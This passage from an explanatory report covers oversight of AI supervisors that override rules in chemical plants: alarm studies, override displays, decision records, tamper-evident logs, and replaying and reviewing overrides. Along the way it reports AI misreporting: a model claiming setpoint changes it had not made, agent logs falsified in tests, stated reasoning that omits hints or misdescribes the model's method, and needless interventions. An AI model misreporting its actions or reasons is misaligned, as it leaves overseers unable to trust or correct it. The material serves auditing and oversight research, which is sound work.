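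Every volunteer faced three faults. In the first, automatic pressure control failed on the methanol tank. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and they had to switch to a slow backup. In the third, the cooling failed, which caused an alarm flood. Only a worker out in the plant could repair the cooling, and the volunteers had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

Amazu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of success with two statistical models, which disagree about the flood.

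| Fault and model | Ordinary alarms | Rationalised alarms | On-screen procedures added | AI support added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply, Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply, logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Alarm flood, Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Alarm flood, logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

In both models, every group's estimated success rate in the pressure-control fault was at least 94%. In the flood, the Bayesian network gives the highest success rate for rationalised alarms with paper procedures, the result Amazu and colleagues emphasise, while the logistic regression gives the highest for AI support. The regression codes the groups as numbers from one to four with a single coefficient, so it tends to show steady improvement from each group to the next, whatever the fault. It is therefore poor evidence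 that AI support helped in the flood.

A direct comparison of error rates in the flood gives firmer support, but only to rationalisation. The second group had a lower error rate than the first (p = 0.034), while the later additions made no clear difference. Amazu and colleagues ran almost a hundred such comparisons, and about three would reach that level by chance, so even this result should be treated with caution. The simulator logged a similar number of alarms in both groups, so any benefit probably came from how the screen presented them.

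The AI support did help with the two simpler faults. Its users reacted and recovered faster and had fewer alarms than the group with only on-screen procedures. This suggests advice is most useful before alarms accumulate, and early notice of an override may be useful for the same reason.

The number of alarms was among the strongest predictors of error in both models, but mistakes at the controls also set off alarms, so this does not prove that alarms cause errors. The finding is consistent with the benchmark rates, but it cannot show whether ten alarms in ten minutes is the right limit.

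### Whether late reports leave operators with the wrong picture

Sorting reports this way means that operators hear about some overrides late or in groups. One objection is that they will meanwhile make decisions without knowing that the plant has changed. An operator who still believes that the column's pressure limit is 1.12 bar may see 1.14 bar, conclude that the standby logic has failed and shut the column down by hand. Another may see production fall and search for a blocked pipe when in fact the system has cut the feed.

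A second study of the formaldehyde plant shows that people can perform well while being less aware of the situation. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 people who all had on-screen procedures, about half of whom also had AI suggestions. Those with the suggestions acted faster, had fewer alarms and reported less workload, but they scored lower on questionnaires about their awareness of the situation. The plant ran about equally well in both groups. Eye tracking showed that those with the suggestions concentrated on them more than on the procedures.

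This evidence is suggestive at best. The abstract describes the support as increasing awareness, which contradicts the comparison between the groups. The studies by Abbas and colleagues and by Amazu and colleagues come from the same research project and may share participants. If people who received advice at once and carried it out themselves were less aware of the plant, prompt reports alone will not guarantee that operators understand its state correctly.

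A continuous display of active overrides would answer the objection better. The IEC standard similarly provides for separate displays of alarms that operators have temporarily hidden, alarms that are out of service, and alarms that the design suppresses. An override display would show each rule the system is departing from, its usual and present values, the reason for the override, and when it will end. An operator who sees 1.14 bar could then check the display and find that the current limit is 1.25 bar. A late summary would do less harm because operators would not depend on it to know the current state of the plant.

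Software may group overrides that have ended, but each active one needs its own line, because an operator who reads "three feed cuts" cannot tell whether the feed is low now. The displayed values should come from the controllers, because Joo and Kim's AI model sometimes reported setpoint changes it had not made. An override that has ended should stay on the display until its effects have passed, for example until the reflux drum has refilled.

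Operators may not look at the display, or may read it without taking it in, just as Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing them. An override that changes the effect of the next command therefore needs a notice as well. A display with 30 active overrides would be as hard to use as an alarm flood, so engineers could cap the number active at once and require approval for any more. Neither formaldehyde study tested such a display, so a plant should try it on a training simulator, stopping the exercise at intervals to ask operators which rules are overridden.

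## What the record of an override must contain

Notices and shift summaries help people run the plant for the next few hours. Someone who investigates an override months later, perhaps because a customer has rejected the product, has only the stored data. The decision record is the part of those data that lets people reconstruct an override and its authorisation. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar aim for AI models in general, which is to link technical events to the people who own, approve or waive them.

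### What an investigator will ask

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the system see? | The readings it received, their times and sensor quality; the versions of the AI model and its software |
| Which rule did it depart from? | The rule's number, version and normal value |
| What would the rule have done? | A forecast without the override, made at the time |
| What else did the system consider? | Other options, including any that automatic checks refused |
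| Who or what authorised it? | The permission, its limits and expiry; any human decision, with the name and time |
| What did the system do? | The command, the value read back from the controller and the measured effect |
| What followed? | Readings until the effects had passed, side effects and how the override ended |

The record must contain the input the AI model received, which may differ from what the sensors measured. Alhazmi's AI model, for example, left the product off target until the summary it received included the size of the deviation. An investigator with only the plant's readings would have concluded that the model had this information and failed to act on it. The record must also include sensor quality, so that investigators can tell a bad decision from a sound one based on a faulty gauge.

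A model's name is not enough to identify the software. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, and a language model's behaviour also depends on its instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing a hash of each rule file, tool definition and recalled memory that the model receives. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. The hash can later confirm which file the model used, if someone has kept the file.

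The record needs a separate field for the forecast of what would happen without the override, because the override prevents those events from happening. Anyone who reconstructs the forecast later will know how the fault turned out, and may judge the decision by facts that nobody had at the time.

The log should also include refused overrides, because a plant that records only completed ones can't count how often its operators or its checks stopped a bad one. Joo and Kim log every command to their air-drying plant, whether the software accepts or refuses it. In *Spike-Killer*, Zeng and Yang (2026) keep records of the failed, refused and reversed actions of an AI assistant that tunes a Windows computer. *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, also stores the result of each check and the version of the permission applied.

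Zeng and Yang also show why a "success" message is weak evidence of what a command did. Their assistant was supposed to remove one start-up entry, but its command deleted the whole list. A later check revealed the damage, and they rebuilt the list from an earlier inventory. They recommend comparing neighbouring settings as well as the intended one. The record of a feed cut on the invented distillation column should therefore include the steam and the liquid returned from the reflux drum.

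ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, a standard in final draft, sets out a common information model for event logs, so plants may not have to invent the whole format.

### What plants already record

A process historian is a database of plant readings over time. *ProvICS* (2026), a design for detecting intruders in control systems, describes the historian as a passive archive that collects values from the supervisory layer and sends no commands. Some historians also hold diagnostics, alarms and events, according to Yokogawa's *New Roles for Process Historians*. A historian can show that the column's feed fell from 60% to 40%, but not whether a person, a programmed rule or an AI model made the cut, unless engineers have set it up to store the source of each setpoint change.

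The alarm and event journal lists when each alarm started and ended, when an operator acknowledged it, and what operators changed on their screens. It may show an approval as a click by a named user, without the forecast that the user saw. It does not record options that the AI model evaluated but never proposed.

A sequence-of-events recorder captures much faster changes, such as a breaker opening. Trystar, which sells electrical equipment, describes recorders that monitor up to 32 on–off signals, sample them at least 1,000 times a second and timestamp each change to within about a millisecond. Such a recorder could show which of two pumps stopped first, but it would miss a change in the feed setpoint, because a setpoint is not an on–off signal.

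The operator log is often the only place where people give reasons. But they tend to write it after an upset, when they already know the outcome, and they can describe only the parts of the AI system's decision that the system showed them.

These older records therefore omit most of what the AI system saw, considered and had permission to do. They are still valuable because the system does not write them.

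### How a historian loses a short event

Many historians discard readings to save space. Control Global gives the example of a tank that fills steadily for eight hours and leaves only two stored points. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, explain the usual method, swinging-door compression. The historian stores a first reading, y₀, and engineers choose a tolerance, Δ. For each later reading y, taken t minutes after the first, the method amounts to computing two slopes:

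upper slope = (y − y₀ − Δ) / t

lower slope = (y − y₀ + Δ) / t

The historian tracks the largest upper slope and the smallest lower slope so far. It stores nothing new until that upper slope exceeds that lower slope, then stores the previous reading and starts again from there. To show the trend later, it joins the stored points with straight lines.

Suppose the column's historian reads the pressure every minute, with Δ set to 0.03 bar. The pressure is 1.00 bar for ten minutes, 1.05 bar at minute 11, and 1.00 bar again from minute 12. The historian stores nothing until minute 17, when it saves the reading from minute 16, so the record omits the jump even though it was larger than Δ. If the supervisory system cut the feed at minute 11 because the pressure was above 1.03 bar and rising, an investigator would see a feed cut with no apparent cause.

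Real archives can be heavily compressed. Thornhill and colleagues examined 21 measurements from one industrial historian and estimated that it had kept as few as one reading in 94. They suggest analyzing data only if the historian kept at least one reading in three, and even then with caution. Only five of the 21 measurements met that standard. Setpoints and limits can tolerate more compression because they stay constant for long periods. *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems* (Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues, 2025) reports that overly aggressive compression missed 35% of brief anomalies in tests on simulated signals.

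Even with compression off, a historian misses events that fall between readings. According to Control Global, a historian probably samples no more than once a second, and the server beside Joo and Kim's plant logged about every 15 seconds. One reading a second is ample for tracking a pressure that rises by 0.02 bar a minute, but not for recording an electrical fault.

The simplest remedy is to copy the uncompressed readings into the decision record, from about half an hour before the override until its effects have passed. Twenty measurements a second for two hours is 144,000 values, or only a few megabytes.

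### Clocks that disagree

During the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, power lines across Michigan disconnected at 4:10:37 pm. One second later, a large power station tripped and two more transmission paths opened. A clock error of one second could have made an effect appear to come before its cause. *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force, 2003) reports that some time stamps were wrong because the recording computers had fallen behind or nobody had calibrated their clocks to the national time standard. Investigators had to find the reliable times and check the others against them. NERC, the organisation responsible for grid reliability in North America, later proposed a standard for event recorders to carry out two of the task force's recommendations.

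The column changes more slowly, but an approval and the resulting command may be only two seconds apart. If the approval software's clock is five seconds fast, an authorised feed cut will seem to have happened before its approval. Network Time Protocol, a common method of setting computer clocks, is designed to keep them within a few milliseconds of standard time. Trystar warns that the protocol works less well when messages take longer in one direction than in the other.

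Cross-references protect against clock errors. If the approval software issues an unpredictable number with each approval and the command must include it, the approval must have come before the command, whatever the clocks show. Each record should also include the clock error found at the last check.

### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

An investigator also needs to know whether someone has altered the log. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for AI agents, uses a hash chain:

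1. The software writes the entry's content in a fixed format, so that the same facts always produce the same text.
2. It combines the text with the entry's number and the hash of the previous entry, and computes a new hash from all three.
3. It stores the new hash with the entry.
4. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the first entry onwards and reports the first mismatch.

Suppose entry 2,118 shows a feed cut to 40%, and someone changes it to 60%. The entry no longer matches its hash. If they replace that hash, entry 2,119 no longer matches its own hash, which depends on the old one. To hide the change, they would have to recompute the hash of every later entry.

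A person with full control of a hash-chained log can change its entries without being detected. They can also delete the latest entries because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, a chain cut short is still valid. The plant should therefore regularly send the newest hash and the number of entries to someone outside the team that runs the log. Any later change to the entries covered by that hash will then show up.

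But a valid chain does not show that the entries were true when the software wrote them, or that it wrote every entry it should have. According to *Mandato*, an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting its operator, but this can cover only entries that reached the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that an AI agent's log alone cannot establish that the agent had permission for everything it sent. They compare two possible histories. In one, the agent has permission for everything it sends. In the other, it also sends something without permission and leaves that out of its log. The log is identical in both, so no check of it can tell them apart.

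### Why the system that acts needs a second writer

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this limit on AI coding agents. They made the software that runs an agent falsify its own log, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs. A second log, kept by a separate process, exposed every falsification.

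Logs can be incomplete without any sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used tool, left out some of the AI model's attempted actions in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. Careful reading is also an unreliable way to catch alterations. When Dai, Yang and colleagues altered 115 logs in one place each, panels of three people noticed 37% of the changes and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered logs. Automatic comparison with the second log did far better. In a later test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold in an industrial plant.

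The second writer also has to record the outcome itself, not just the messages about it. In another test, the software changed a failed result into a pass before it reached the AI model or the model's log. The second log's copy of the messages contained the same false result, but its separate record of how the test program had ended revealed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The equivalent on the column is a flow meter whose readings reach the historian without passing through the supervisory system.

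Several components can therefore write to one decision record. The supervisory system records what it evaluated, the approval software records who approved what, the component that changes the setpoint records the command, and the historian supplies the effect. Mylonas and colleagues use a similar division when they test their grid assistant, checking its safety rules against the control layer's log instead of the language model's account.

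Zhao and colleagues recommend comparing such records in both directions. Every override in the supervisory system's log should match a setpoint change in the historian, and every setpoint outside its rule should match an override in the log. Even a compressed historian is suitable, since it usually preserves setpoints well. The comparison fails if both records depend on the same broken sensor, because they will match but both be wrong.

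### How long to keep it

Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where possible, which limits who can see it. This is risky for plant readings, because if the historian later compresses its data, a record that points to it will lead to values the AI model never received.

The full readings should be kept at least until people have reviewed the override and inspected any equipment it may have strained, which may mean waiting for the next maintenance shutdown. The law may require keeping them longer. *aiAuthZ* removes old details without breaking the hash chain by erasing the encrypted contents of expired entries, keeping their hashes and decisions, and logging the erasure. Investigators can then still prove that an override took place, but they can no longer work out whether it was sensible.

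### The record of a feed cut

The invented record below covers the column's third feed cut of the night. The cooling pump faltered at 02:48, and the supervisory system reduced the feed to the permitted 60% while it requested approval to reduce it to 40%.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 2,118, with the hash of entry 2,117 | Log server |
| Clock error | Under 10 milliseconds on all systems | Time server |
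| Readings at 02:48:00 | Pressure 1.04 bar, rising by 0.02 bar a minute; cooling valve fully open; reflux drum 52% full | Control system |
| Sensor quality | Pressure good, second gauge within 0.01 bar; drum level good, calibrated 12 May | Control system |
| Versions | Supervisory software 4.2; AI model 17; instructions 9; automatic checks 3.1 | Log server |
| Suspected fault | Cooling pump failing | Supervisory system |
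| Rule | R-12, version 3: feed at least 60% of normal | Control system |
| Forecast under the rule | Pressure rises by 0.005 bar a minute at 60% feed; column goes to standby at 03:04 | Checking software |
| Options | Feed at 40%: proposed. Pressure limit at 1.25 bar: rejected, less margin below the trip | Supervisory system |
| Standing permission | FC-2, expires at next maintenance shutdown; not valid for a third cut within eight hours | Approval software |
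| Human decision | Approval 731, by the operator on console 2 at 02:53:10: feed and steam to 40% for up to 30 minutes; valid until 02:56 | Approval software |
| Check before action | 02:53:11: pressure 1.065 bar, drum 47% full, all conditions met | Checking software |
| Command | 02:53:12, under approval 731: feed and steam setpoints from 60% to 40%; both values read back | Component with write access |
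| Measured effect | Feed and steam at 40% of normal by 02:54:30; return flow reduced to match | Historian, from flow meters |
| What followed | Pressure peaked at 1.07 bar; drum never below 41%; spare pump on at 03:05; feed restored at 03:10; product held for testing | Historian and operator log |

Without a forecast of what would have happened under the rule, an investigator can't conclude that the override was needed, and might think the cut was an overreaction because the pressure never passed 1.07 bar. The forecast has the column going to standby at 03:04, a minute before the crew started the spare pump. The cut therefore probably prevented a standby, although a forecast 16 minutes ahead could easily be wrong by more than a minute.

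Without approval 731, nobody can conclude that the operator authorised this cut. The event journal may show a click at 02:53:10, but not what the operator agreed to. Under the rules Zhao and colleagues propose, the override was unauthorised if the approval software's own log is complete for the night and contains no approval for a cut to 40%. If that log is lost, the question stays undecided, and the loss is a separate record-keeping fault.

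Without the measured feed and steam flows, engineers cannot conclude that the cut worked. The controller accepted the new setpoints and the pressure levelled off, but both could also have happened if the feed valve stuck at 60% while the failing pump partly recovered. Engineers who overlooked that possibility could extend the standing permission because of a feed cut that never happened.

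## Explaining and reviewing overrides afterwards

Even with a complete record, people still have to decide whether an override was right and whether the system may make it again. They usually begin by asking for an explanation, a word that covers three different things:

- The cause of the output is whatever made the software issue the command, such as a particular sensor reading.
- The engineering justification is the argument that the action suited the state of the plant.
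- The self-account is the text an AI model produces when someone asks for its reasons.

In the hypothetical distillation column example, the pressure reading and the position of the cooling valve may have caused the third feed cut of the night. The justification for the cut is that the column would otherwise have gone to standby at 03:04. The software's own account might read "Cooling is failing, so I reduced the feed." Engineers find the cause by experimenting on the software, and the justification by working out what the plant would have done without the cut. The software's account is only text, and it may match both, one or neither.

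CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people struggle to correct or audit an AI system whose decisions they cannot explain. The agencies call it "an open question" whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial plants.

### Finding causes in a learned controller

A controller like the one at Yokkaichi outputs no reasons for its actions, so engineers have to probe it from outside. One method, feature attribution, estimates how much each input contributed to an output. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applied two versions of this method to a learned controller for the compressors that supply air to a tool factory. The tests used recorded factory data, not the running compressors.

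The simpler method changes each input very slightly and measures how far the output moves. The other, SHAP, compares the output with a reference. Suppose the column's controller sets the feed to 100% in an ordinary state, 80% if only the pressure is high, 100% if only the cooling valve is fully open, and 40% if both are true. If the pressure changes first, it accounts for 20 points of the 60-point cut and the valve for 40. If the valve changes first, the pressure accounts for all 60. SHAP averages the two orders, crediting the pressure with 40 points and the valve with 20. But if engineers choose a reference state in which the valve is already fully open, SHAP credits the pressure with all 60, so an attribution means little without its reference.

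In the compressor study, both methods ranked air pressure as the most important input. In one configuration, SHAP ranked the state of a compressor second, while the other method ranked the demand forecast second. Bezold and colleagues also examined a controller after only five rounds of training and found that it relied more on a compressor's state than on the pressure. They consider explanations of such a poor controller uninformative. A reviewer might disagree, since heavy reliance on the wrong input is a good reason to withdraw a permission.

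Attribution also describes the controller, not the plant, so a high score for the drum level does not show that the drum was in danger. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that standard attributions are correlational and may not reflect causal mechanisms.

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn counterfactual, or "what if", questions into simulations of four connected water tanks with a learned controller. A user could ask what would happen with one pump held at a fixed voltage, with more cautious adjustments, or with a simple on–off controller. In one case, the water level in a tank initially moved away from its target, which looked like a mistake. Reversing the controller's moves prevented this but caused a larger deviation in another tank and made control worse overall. The best language model chose the right kind of analysis for about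 97% of 90 test questions. However, Kim and colleagues did their own assessment of the written explanations, using a few examples.

Engineers can also train a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short decision tree, to imitate the controller. People can read the tree directly, but Bezold and colleagues note that surrogates may be reliable only in situations that were common in the training data. Overrides are rare, so a surrogate could get them wrong even if it matches nearly every other decision. For example, a controller that decides every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days. If only one is an override, a surrogate that matches 99.9% of the decisions could still be wrong about that one.

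If a language model writes up the results, the wording of the request matters. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines a language model's explanations of an energy-grid controller's actions. The model was asked to explain why the controller had chosen an action, which assumes that the choice was correct, and to focus on practical implications, "not the math". Reviewers should instead ask the model whether the action was consistent with the readings. The paper proposes similar neutral wording but does not test it.

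### What a language model's stated reasons are worth

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this reasoning faithful if it includes every important cause of the answer and correctly describes how those causes produced it. It need not describe every internal calculation. They found that 14 of 37 recent papers on autonomous robots and vehicles treated written reasoning as faithful, so the assumption is common in systems that control machinery.

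A standard test of AI explanations adds a hint to a question and checks whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that such tests can overstate how often explanations leave out what influenced the answer.

Reviewers may learn more from a model's reasoning than from its final answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of cases, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Both mentioned it in 32.4% of cases, and neither did in 11.8%. The share mentioned only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. Young searched for keywords, so a mention was not necessarily an admission that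 the hint had influenced the answer. Even so, a plant that stores only the short reason shown to operators may lose the most useful part of the model's account.

Written reasoning also affects some decisions more than others. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in a model's correct reasoning, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With the small model Gemma 2 9B, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions in many subjects, and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. On the easy problems, the model usually reached the right answer despite the altered step. The written reasons may therefore have had little effect on a routine feed cut, but may have shaped the response to a complicated upset. The test shows only whether the text influenced the answer, which may also have depended on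 something the text omits.

Reading a model's reasoning carefully does not reliably identify the step that mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured each step's effect by having a model finish the problem 50 times from that point. Two steps in one solution both began with the model checking for an error. One had no effect, and the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text picked out important steps better than a simple baseline did, but scored far below the best result the measurements allowed.

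The best evidence in favour of self-accounts comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether an explanation of one decision helped other models predict what the same model would do in a similar case, and calculated

share of errors removed = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 80% to 85% correct, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, explanations removed 11–37% of the errors. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it would avoid active intervention, but it intervened when the sexes of the people involved were swapped.

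None of these experiments involved a plant override, but they support treating a model's explanation of its own action as a hypothesis to test. If the model's explanation for cutting the feed is that the pressure was rising, engineers can rerun it with steady pressure and otherwise identical inputs to see whether it still cuts the feed. They need several runs because identical inputs can produce different outputs and explanations, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out.

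*Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports a similar test. The model always copied its evidence accurately from the data, but removing that evidence changed only 73% of its decisions. The stated reasons could still be true for the other 27%, since other evidence may have been enough by itself. Engineers could check for this on the column by changing the pressure and valve readings together as well as separately.

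### Good reasons and real causes

An explanation can soundly justify a system's output and still be wrong about how the system produced it. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with remembered sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one, which justifies the answer but is not the method it used.

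In the simulated chemical plant, Alhazmi similarly found that a fault classifier was right in only 52.1% of new cases, yet the actions chosen from its labels prevented a trip in all 16. The same protective control loops worked for many different faults, so a wrong diagnosis often led to a suitable action.

An override can also be fully explainable but unjustified. Alhazmi's script has nine alarm rules, and anyone can read the rule that triggered each action. In a larger test, the script still intervened in 78 of 135 runs in which the plant needed no help.

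Reviewers therefore need the justification to judge whether the override was appropriate, and the cause to judge whether the system is likely to act well next time. If the column's AI model cut the feed because it had learned to do so whenever a pump alarm sounds, the third cut was still appropriate. But the next alarm might come from a pump unrelated to cooling, and the model would cut the feed then too.

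### Replaying the third feed cut

A review begins by reconstructing the situation at 02:53 from the decision record. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) proposes first checking whether the evidence allows a replay, only a degraded replay, or none. Besides the versions, inputs and permissions already in the record, the check covers the model's randomness settings, what any monitor could see, and whatever engineers need to recreate the surroundings. If the supplier has since deleted the column's AI model, engineers can still replay the plant to test the justification, but they can no longer experiment on the model to find the cause.

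The replay must run on a simulator that cannot send commands to the real plant, as in *DNative-Twin* (2026). Engineers first replay events as they happened, including the feed cut. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires a replay of a fully recorded digital system to reproduce its state exactly, though a language model need not repeat the same words. A simulation will never match a physical plant exactly, but the simulated pressure should peak near 1.07 bar and the reflux drum should fall to about 41% full. If the simulator shows 1.10 bar, engineers have to correct it before using it for any other prediction.

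They then return to 02:53 and run the simulation without the override, leaving the feed at the permitted 60%. The result is sensitive to small errors. The recorded forecast is based on the pressure rising by 0.005 bar a minute, but at 0.0045 the pressure would still have been just under the 1.12-bar limit when the crew started the spare pump at 03:05.

One run is therefore not enough. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well people and software diagnose failures of AI agents, substitutes one action, repeats the replay several times and reports the fraction of successes. For the column, if every rate from 0.004 to 0.006 bar a minute is equally likely, about 70% of the replays without the cut end in standby. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* cautions that changing one factor does not by itself prove causation, so engineers also need to state what they assumed about everything else, such as when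 the crew would act.

The starting point matters too. Suppose the drum gauge had been reading too high since 02:30, causing the system to drain the drum. Correcting only the 02:53 reading would show how that reading affected the decision made then. To find the gauge's total effect, engineers would have to start before 02:30, because the earlier readings had already changed the drum level. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) makes this distinction for AI agents in general.

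The reviewers can now compare the override with the programmed rule. The cut reduced production for 17 minutes and required some product testing, while following the rule would probably have led to a standby. They should also simulate the best alternative that broke no rule. The cooling pump had already faltered twice by 02:27, and if the crew had switched to the spare then, the second and third cuts might have been unnecessary.

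### Judging the decision without its outcome

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was, once people know that it happened. If the crew had started the spare pump at 02:55, a reviewer might call the third cut an overreaction. But nobody in the control room knew at 02:53 when the spare would start.

To limit this bias, someone other than the reviewer should prepare two files. The first covers events up to the command and includes the forecast made at the time. The reviewer writes down a verdict and the reasons before opening the second, which contains the outcome. The outcome then helps to show whether the forecast was accurate and whether the system needs repair. This works best when the reviewer receives both cases that ended well and cases that ended badly, because a reviewer who receives only failures can guess the outcome.

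Good outcomes also mislead people. An override with a one-in-ten chance of causing a trip will look successful nine times out of ten. All but one of the needless interventions by Alhazmi's AI models ended without a trip, so a reviewer who looked only at outcomes would have approved nearly all of them. The nine-rule script did even better by that measure. It kept the plant running in 191 of 192 runs, compared with 189 under full conventional control, but the plant spent about eleven times as many time steps outside its constraints.

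### Choosing what to do next

The findings about justification and cause together suggest an outcome.

| Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The action was justified, and tests support the suspected cause | Endorse the override |
| The action was justified, but the system took it for a bad reason | Repair the system, and suspend the permission where that reason could do harm |
| The action was unjustified because of a faulty sensor, model or program | Repair the fault, and withdraw the permission until the system passes a test |
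| The action was unjustified, although everything worked as designed | Withdraw or narrow the permission |
| The action was justified, and the same override keeps recurring | Change the rule, or repair the equipment that makes the override necessary |

The third feed cut can be endorsed if the tests support its cause, but endorsing it does not authorise the next cut or lift the suspension of the standing permission. If the process engineer concludes that 60% is the wrong minimum, changing it has to go through the plant's formal change procedure.

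When reviewers cannot reach a verdict, for instance because the historian discarded the readings they need, they should say so and leave the override unendorsed. Otherwise, poor records would make it easier for a system to keep its permission to override.

### How endorsed overrides become normal practice

A plant can abandon a rule without anyone deciding to, a process often called the normalisation of deviance. Suppose the control software sets a column's minimum feed at 60%, and reviewers endorse one cut to 40% in January, two more in February and six in March. Each decision is reasonable given a failing pump. By April, the 60% minimum is still in the software, but operators expect the cuts, planners allow for the lost production and the pump repair no longer seems urgent.

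Past success makes this worse because people treat it as proof of safety. If each increase in the pressure limit has a 1% chance of ending in a trip, there is still about a 60% chance that 50 in a row will pass without one. Those 50 successes are therefore weak evidence of whether the risk is 1% or almost zero.

The baseline for comparison can also drift. A reviewer who has accepted a limit of 1.15 bar may see 1.18 as only slightly higher, and then 1.21 and 1.24. Each step is just 0.03 bar, but together they cut the margin below the trip from 0.23 to 0.11 bar. Every review should compare the override with the original rule of 1.12 bar, not with the last accepted override.

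The plant also needs a point at which someone has to decide what to do about a rule that is repeatedly overridden. For example, after the third endorsed override of the same rule in three months, a named engineer could have two weeks to change the rule, remove the cause or stop the overrides. Changing the rule may well be the right choice. If the engineer does nothing, the permission to override the rule should lapse, so that the old rule applies again rather than being replaced without a decision.

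### Which overrides to review

A plant with one override a month can review them all. A busier plant has to choose. If each override has a chance f of being reviewed and k of them were wrong, then

chance of reviewing at least one wrong override = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If reviewers check a random tenth of overrides and five are wrong in a month, the chance that they see at least one of the five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to review about 45% of all overrides. If they still review only a tenth but the same problem continues for three months, producing 15 wrong overrides, the chance rises to 79%, so a small random sample can find a persistent fault but will probably find it late. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every wrong override they examine. If they recognise only 60%, the monthly chance falls from 41% to 27%.

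Selecting overrides for review by risk can do much better. Suppose the plant makes 100 overrides a month, five of them wrong, and has time to review ten. Software flags 20 as risky. The table shows the chance of reviewing at least one wrong override if the flags include four of the five wrong ones, and if they include none.

| Ten reviews a month | Flags include four of the five | Flags include none |
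|---|---|---|
| Ten at random from all 100 | 41% | 41% |
| Ten at random from the 20 flagged | 94% | 0% |
| Eight from the flagged, two from the other 80 | 87% | 12% |

Reviewing a mix of flagged and randomly chosen overrides is slightly less effective than reviewing only flagged ones when the flags are good, but it offers some protection when they are bad. Over several months, the random reviews also show how often the flags miss a wrong override, which reviews of flagged cases cannot show. Engineers must keep the two groups separate when they estimate an error rate, because four mistakes among ten flagged overrides do not mean that 40% of all overrides are wrong.

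Useful reasons to flag an override for review include a move away from a safe state, an unfamiliar fault, a large gap between the predicted and measured effects, and a third use of the same permission. A persuasive explanation from the system should not exempt its override from review. Software can also replay every override with little computation and flag those where following the rule would have worked better. Random reviews should be unpredictable so that nobody can prepare for them.

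### Who should review them

The reviewer should be someone who did not approve the override, grant the standing permission or build the AI system, because anyone who did would be judging their own work. A suitable pair might be a process engineer from another unit, who can judge whether the override was justified, and a control specialist, who can check what caused it. The operator who was on shift should give evidence, since the record may omit a phone call or a strange noise from a pump. The supplier can answer questions about the software but should not decide the outcome of the review.

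CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend regular review sessions with suppliers, governance boards and operators. These meetings suit general problems, but withdrawing a permission may be harder when a supplier or production manager is present. The reviewers therefore need the authority to suspend a permission themselves, and should report to someone whose bonus does not depend on the column's output.

The reviewers' tools should also be independent. Reviewers who use the same simulator that approved the override may repeat its error, which is another reason to compare the simulator with the plant's actual readings first. An AI reviewer can't easily replace a person. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites a benchmark in which judges detected incomplete justifications of rule-based decisions at a rate close to chance. Reviewers of overrides have to notice when a justification omits a fact such as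 a draining reflux drum.

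## What laws and official guidance require

Laws and official guidance limit how freely a plant's owners and reviewers can decide when a person must approve a departure from a rule, or what the plant must record about it. These include American rules on process safety, nuclear power and medicines, European rules on AI, machinery and medicines, and joint guidance from several governments' cyber-security agencies. Most of the rules already in force were written before AI supervisors existed.

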